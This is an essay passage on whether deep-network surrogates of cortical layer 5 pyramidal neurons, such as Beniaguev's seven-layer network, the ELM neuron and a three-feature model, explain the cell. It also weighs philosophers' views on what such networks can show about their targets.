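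Near-zero weights are informative even if nothing inside a network matches the cell. After Beniaguev and colleagues removed the NMDA receptors, a network that gave the apical tuft almost no weight still explained 95.0% of the variance in the soma's voltage. The tuft could therefore account for at most about 5% of the variance beyond what the other inputs predict. This reasoning depends on the network's accuracy and on which inputs can reach its output, but not on what its hidden units represent. It applies only to the random inputs in the test, and the tuft might matter more if many of its synapses were active together.

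Large weights support much less, because a later layer can cancel what an earlier one passes on. The same problem affects the researchers' inference, from the tuft's wider filters, that exact timing matters less there. Suppose one unit adds up the last 40 milliseconds of tuft input and another adds up the last 39. Both filters are wide, but a later layer can subtract one output from the other to isolate the input that arrived in a single millisecond. A direct test would be to shift the tuft's input spikes by a few milliseconds in the simulated cell and see whether its firing changes.

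The conclusion that NMDA receptors make the cell harder to imitate comes from removing the receptors and comparing the sizes of the networks needed to imitate the cell with and without them. This comparison can work even though the networks do not resemble the cell, provided that the search for a small network works about equally well in both cases. A single hidden unit was enough for the integrate-and-fire neuron but not for the cell without NMDA receptors, so other parts of the cell must add some complexity too.

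A further proposal by Beniaguev and colleagues would require the surrogate's parts to correspond much more closely to the neuron's. They suggest that the cortex resembles a very deep network in which learning changes only the first layer of each neuron's surrogate, while the later layers stay fixed. This treats strengthening a synapse as increasing the weights on one input. But every synapse of a given type had the same fixed strength in the simulation, so the training data don't show what happens when strengths change. When Beniaguev later adjusted the connections to make the network compute XOR, the simulated cell did not fully match it. ELSC is more cautious, describing the complexity as potential and leaving how much of it the brain uses to future work.

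### Depth as a measure of complexity

Beniaguev and colleagues propose that, under certain assumptions, the size of a neuron's surrogate could serve as an index of the neuron's computational power. Segev, quoted in Medical Xpress (2021), gives the example of one neuron that needs a surrogate with seven layers and another that needs one with nine. Segev suggests comparing mouse and human neurons this way.

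One accurate network proves that a neuron needs no more layers than that network has. To prove that the neuron needs that many, researchers would have to rule out every shallower network. The network's makers accept that their figure is only an upper limit, but comparing upper limits doesn't show which of two neurons needs more layers. If one needs at most seven and the other at most nine, the second might still need fewer.

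*Biophysical and computational insights from modeling human cortical pyramidal neurons* (Shapira, Aizenbud and colleagues, 2025) reviews a comparison that avoids part of this problem. Researchers trained networks of various depths, each with 128 units per layer, to imitate simulated neurons from layers 2 and 3 of the human and rat cortex. At every depth, the networks for the human neuron had a smaller area under the ROC curve. Using the same networks for both species makes the comparison fairer, because a poor search should affect both results. However, the published curves compare one representative neuron from each species, and show only that the human one is harder for this type of network to imitate.

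Shapira and colleagues attribute the difference to the human neuron's larger, more complicated dendritic tree and to NMDA receptors that respond more steeply to voltage. They also describe a measure that needs no surrogate, for which Guy Eyal and colleagues counted how many separate NMDA spikes the dendrites of a simulated neuron could produce at once without making the cell fire. The human neuron could produce about 25 and the rat neuron 14. The human neuron is more complex by this measure, as it is in the network comparison, and the measure also identifies a physical difference between the two neurons.

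The number of layers also depends on what each unit can do. Albert Gidon and colleagues found calcium spikes in human dendrites that are largest when the input just reaches the threshold and smaller when it is stronger. A unit that behaves like this, adding two bits and giving 1 only if the sum is 1, computes XOR in a single step. An ordinary unit, whose output can only rise as its weighted sum rises, cannot compute XOR without a hidden layer, so a network of ordinary units would need two steps to imitate one step in the dendrite.

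### A much smaller model of the same cell

Spieler and colleagues fitted the simulated layer 5 cell with a recurrent model, the Expressive Leaky Memory (ELM) neuron. It keeps a fading trace of each of the 1,278 inputs and has a set of *memory units*. Every millisecond, a small network with one hidden layer combines the traces with the memory units' current values and proposes a change $\Delta m_t$ to each unit. The unit then updates its value:

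$$m_t = \kappa\, m_{t-1} + \lambda\,(1-\kappa)\,\Delta m_t, \qquad \kappa = e^{-\Delta t/\tau_m}$$

The time constant $\tau_m$ determines how slowly the unit's value decays, $\Delta t$ is the length of a step, and $\lambda$ scales the changes. If $\tau_m$ is 25 milliseconds and $\Delta t$ is 1 millisecond, then $\kappa$ is about 0.96, so the unit loses about 4% of its value at each step unless new input replaces it. Weighted sums of the memory units give the predicted spikes and voltage.

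The table shows how many trainable parameters different models needed to reach an area of 0.991, the level that the original network achieved.

| Model | Parameters |
|---|---|
| Seven-layer convolutional network | About 10 million |
| LSTM, a standard recurrent network | 266,000 |
| ELM neuron | 53,000 |
| ELM neuron with virtual branches | 8,104 |

An even smaller version with virtual branches had 5,329 parameters and an area above 0.9915. The known upper limit on the number of parameters needed has therefore fallen by a factor of nearly 2,000, although the cell is the same. The ELM neurons in the table also predicted the voltage much better than the convolutional network did.

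These results make it hard to treat seven as a fact about the neuron. The ELM neuron has a single hidden layer, but it uses that layer again at every step and feeds the result back. Over 100 milliseconds, the effect of an input can pass through the layer 100 times. Its depth is one if we count distinct layers and 100 if we count steps, and neither number is comparable with seven. The original figure is roughly the depth a convolutional network needs when it can't carry a state forward, at least with the widths and training methods that the researchers tried.

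Spieler and colleagues also removed or restricted parts of their model to see which ones it needed. It needed between 10 and 20 memory units to predict accurately, and it was less accurate without the hidden layer. It worked well enough when every memory unit had a time constant of about 25 milliseconds, close to the membrane time constant that researchers typically use for cortical neurons. This is suggestive, but a model can need many memory units because of its own design, so the number 20 is no better evidence about the cell than the number seven.

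The version with virtual branches offers stronger evidence about the cell. It first adds up the weighted inputs from neighbouring synapses, and it worked well when the grouping followed the cell's shape and worse when the grouping ignored it. This result supports the claim that a weighted sum is a good summary of the input to a short stretch of dendrite. The researchers take it as support for a slightly different claim, that computation within a branch is nearly linear, but the hidden layer can still apply a nonlinear function to each sum.

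Researchers could test this on the simulated cell by replacing the spikes on one stretch with different spikes that have the same weighted sum. If the summary is good, the cell's output should hardly change. The virtual branches are already a more promising intermediate variable than anything found in the seven-layer network, but they don't match real branches one for one. The smallest version has 45 virtual branches with 65 inputs each, or 2,925 places for 1,278 inputs, so the average input belongs to more than two branches. Spieler and colleagues say that their model cannot explain a neuron mechanistically the way a biophysical model does.

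### Three features in one situation

Bast, Fruengel and colleagues (2024), in *Network-neuron interactions underlying sensory responses of layer 5 pyramidal tract neurons*, looked for a description simple enough to understand, accepting that it would cover only one situation. They studied how layer 5 cells respond when a single whisker of an anaesthetised rat is moved. They built seven compartmental models from the shapes of five real cells and placed each at 81 positions in a model of the surrounding cortex, which supplied realistic input for nine whiskers.

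The researchers grouped synapses by type, distance from the soma and time of activation, and searched for the features that best predicted a spike. Three were enough: the number of excitatory and inhibitory synapses that had recently been active, their position on the dendrites, and the time since the cell last fired. One can write the resulting model as

$$D(t) = \sum_k a(x_k)\,b(t-t_k), \qquad p(t) = f\big(D(t) - r(t-t_{\text{last}})\big)$$

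Here $k$ runs over the recent activations, each at a distance $x_k$ from the soma and a time $t_k$. The functions $a$ and $b$ weight the activations by distance and time, with different weights for excitatory and inhibitory synapses. The penalty $r$ lowers the chance of a spike soon after the last one, which occurred at $t_{\text{last}}$, and $f$ turns the result into a probability. The weights fell to about zero at 500 micrometres from the soma. Excitatory input had the most effect after about 4 milliseconds, and inhibitory input after about 9.

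For the cell on which Bast and colleagues developed the method, $D$ alone gave an area under the ROC curve of 0.949, and adding the penalty raised it to 0.990. In 96.7% of trials, the model also correctly predicted whether the cell would fire in the 25 milliseconds after the whisker moved. This was the best result among the seven cells, which averaged 90.9% with a low of 85.0%.

#### A runnable description of the cell

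The three-feature model is a runnable description in the sense relevant to the coarse-graining argument, since it takes new patterns of input and computes its output through an intermediate variable, $D$. This variable has a plausible counterpart in the cell, because the time weights resemble the voltage changes that synapses cause at the soma. The penalty reflects the time ion channels take to recover after a spike. Researchers could test the match by injecting current into the soma and checking whether this affects firing in the same way as a larger $D$.

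Its existence doesn't refute Cao and Yamins, because they deny only that the cell and the seven-layer network share such a description. Researchers would first have to check whether the network accurately predicts responses to whisker input, and then whether changing $D$ inside it has the right effects. The network also receives no record of past spikes, so it would have to infer the time since the last spike from its inputs.

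Bast and colleagues tried a simpler version that distinguished only between synapses near the soma and distant ones, and it was not accurate enough. This counts against the crudest regional description, in which all synapses in a region have equal weight. A description with separate variables for the basal dendrites and the tuft could still work if it gave synapses within the same region different weights.

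#### The cost in scope

The three-feature model is simple partly because it can leave out dendritic calcium spikes, which rarely change the outcome in this situation. In one simulated cell, a calcium spike occurred in the apical dendrite in 18% of trials, but it led to a burst of two spikes at the soma in only 4% of those trials. The model did about as well in trials with calcium spikes (86%) as in trials without them (90%).

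It cannot produce bursts, however, which are more common in awake animals. The Max Planck Institute for Neurobiology of Behavior reports that the same sensory signals can trigger bursts of three spikes when they combine with ongoing input. *An in silico framework for dissecting the mechanistic origins* (Meulemeester, Bast and colleagues, 2026) says that the mathematical form of a reduced model may depend on the experimental condition. A neuron might therefore have a short description for each of several situations but none that covers them all.

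Within its range, the model supports the earlier conclusion about NMDA fairly convincingly. When Bast and colleagues weakened or removed the NMDA conductance in one cell, distant synapses lost influence and inputs combined over a shorter time. Without NMDA, the area under the ROC curve reached 0.99999, so the cell was almost perfectly predictable from weighted sums. Beniaguev and colleagues had reached similar conclusions with different networks and inputs, so the result is unlikely to come from a peculiarity of one surrogate.

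The reduced models also helped to explain why some cells respond to many whiskers and others to few. A cell's position in the cortex, which determines its input, mattered more than its shape or its channels. For whiskers other than the cell's main one, most of the extra drive came from certain neurons in layer 6. Meulemeester and colleagues describe an experiment in living rats in which silencing these neurons in one column of the cortex stopped the layer 5 cells from responding to the corresponding whisker. Robert Egger and colleagues had published that result in 2020, after the detailed simulations had predicted it. The reduced models are consistent with the result but did not predict it.

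Meulemeester and colleagues warn against relying on any single model, however well it fits, because different combinations of parts can produce the same activity. Their group generated 4.2 million versions of the layer 5 cell, and they recommend looking for mechanisms shared by all the versions that reproduce an observation. The same approach could help with surrogates, since a feature that appears in many independently trained networks is less likely to be an accident of one network. But models that agree can still share an omission. The group's early models covered only one column of the cortex and failed to predict the layer 5 responses because they lacked the long horizontal connections between columns.

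### What philosophers ask of a network

Emily Sullivan argued in 2022 that *link uncertainty*, a lack of evidence connecting a model to the phenomenon it is about, is what limits our understanding. On this view, a network can help people understand something even if they cannot follow its inner workings. The evidence linking the layer 5 surrogate's outputs to the simulated cell's outputs is strong, but the evidence linking its hidden units to the dendrites is weak. The evidence linking the surrogate or the simulation to a living neuron will also remain weak until someone tests the simulation's synapses more thoroughly.

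In *Digging deeper with deep learning?*, Beisbart considers someone who learns from a network that something will happen and wants to understand why. This person must accept a largely correct explanation, have good grounds for accepting it, and reason with it. Beisbart's example is a set of 32 networks that have hardly any meteorology built in but predict the weather almost as well as a leading conventional model. Such a network might contain an explanation of tomorrow's storm, but scientists usually don't know whether it does, so they cannot reason with the explanation or justify accepting it.

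Beisbart's claim is weaker than Cao and Yamins's and easier to defend, because it requires only that nobody knows of an explanation inside the network, while theirs requires that none exists. Beisbart also allows that scientists can use a network to gather explanatory information as part of a wider investigation, which fairly describes the NMDA experiment.

In *Deep Neural Networks, Architectural Constraints, and Scientific Representation*, Kieval mainly asks what entitles scientists to reason from a model to its target. With a generic network, they only calculate an output and infer that the target will do the same. They do not reason about the network's parts, because nothing connects those parts to the target. Kieval argues that designing a network around what scientists know about the target gives them some reason to think that its internal variables correspond to real structure in the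 target.

The comparison between the two surrogates of the layer 5 cell fits this view. The virtual branches were based on knowledge of the cell's shape and led to a testable claim about dendrites, while the convolutional network was designed without such knowledge. Kieval rightly holds that the support a design provides can be overturned, because a network designed around the wrong force law can still fit its data well, as the simulation with three attracting bodies showed.

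Kieval also doubts that examining a trained network's units can solve the problem, because doing so explains the network, not the target. That seems too pessimistic for the retina, where the hidden units matched separate recordings from real cells. This comparison provides evidence about the target that examining the network alone does not. Kieval sets aside networks that model how brains perform cognitive tasks as a special case, and the retina models are arguably close to that case.

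Colaço and colleagues, who include Carl Craver, propose five guidelines for debating whether a network explains its target:

1. Define what counts as an explanation.
2. Specify what the model is supposed to explain.
3. Specify which features of the model the modeller attributes to the target.
4. Ask how much explanatory information the model conveys.
5. Clarify what has to be intelligible, and to whom.

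The third guideline clarifies the dispute over the neuron. The network's makers infer from its filters that the tuft needs NMDA receptors to influence firing. This inference is about how the cell depends on the location of its inputs, so it can stand even though the network's layers match no physical subsystems. That mismatch is an objection when they call a cortical neuron a multilayered "deep" processing unit, because they are then attributing something about the network's depth to the cell. The fifth guideline separates two problems that people often confuse. A researcher may fail to understand a network, or may understand it and still not know how its units map onto the target.

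#### Accuracy as the goal

Some researchers would give up the search for mechanisms, at least for whole brains. *A theory of neural emulators* (Mitelut, 2024) proposes training networks on recordings of an animal's brain activity and behaviour until their outputs are indistinguishable from the animal's. Mitelut estimates that recording from 128 sites in each of 15 rodents for two years would produce on the order of 100 trillion data points, about as many as in GPT-4's training data. Mitelut also conjectures that an accurate enough emulator would have the animal's conscious states, although nobody would have explained how they arise.

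The argument relies partly on brain stimulation. Surgeons who stimulate the brains of awake patients can cause emotions, speech or an urge to act, so these states can have abnormal triggers. But the stimulated tissue still has its ordinary cells and connections, so the experiments provide little evidence that the states could occur without the mechanism that normally sustains them.

Mitelut also holds that accurate emulators must implicitly capture the brain's causal dynamics. But Qian and colleagues found that models fitted to partial recordings could reproduce the recorded activity very well with the wrong dynamics, in the form of false line attractors. Accuracy is still a reasonable goal for anyone who needs only predictions, such as an engineer designing a device that decodes intended movements. Accuracy cannot settle whether an emulator is conscious, because a network could predict an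 animal's behaviour perfectly whether or not the network had any experiences.

### How much correspondence each use needs

The uses of a surrogate differ in what has to match the target.

| Use | What has to match | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Limiting complexity from above | Outputs | The limit may reflect the type of network |
| Fast simulation | Outputs, for all the inputs the surrogate will receive | Inputs may differ from the training data |
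| Screening | Outputs, for the inputs that a search selects | The search may exploit the network's errors |
| Suggesting hypotheses | Nothing in advance | People may believe untested hypotheses |
| Mechanistic explanation | Intermediate variables and the effects of changing them | A flexible map may create a false match |

Faster simulation is the easiest use to justify. Beniaguev and colleagues hope that fast surrogates will make it possible to simulate large networks of realistic neurons. Accuracy on separate test inputs is not quite enough, because each surrogate would receive its input from other surrogates. Small errors could change the activity of the whole network and push it outside the range of the training data. Researchers could check for this by running a small network of detailed cells alongside a network of their surrogates.

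In screening, researchers use a fast surrogate to search many possible inputs and then test the most promising ones on the slow simulation or a real cell. The search favours inputs for which the surrogate predicts something unusual, and some of those predictions will be mistakes. Beniaguev's XOR experiment had this problem, but the search still produced a useful candidate.

A hypothesis can come from anywhere, so a surrogate doesn't have to resemble its target to suggest one. Some correspondence is still useful, because it makes the suggestions more likely to be right and helps researchers decide where to intervene. The virtual branches identify a particular stretch of dendrite, for example, but a unit in the fourth layer of the convolutional network doesn't correspond to any part of the cell.

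Explanation requires the most correspondence between the surrogate's parts and the system's, but how much depends on the question. To explain why an anaesthetised rat's layer 5 cell responds to one whisker and not another, a model may need only a variable that sums the cell's weighted inputs. To explain how a calcium spike turns a single spike into a burst, a model needs variables for the voltage in the apical dendrite and at the soma, and these must affect each other as they do in the cell.
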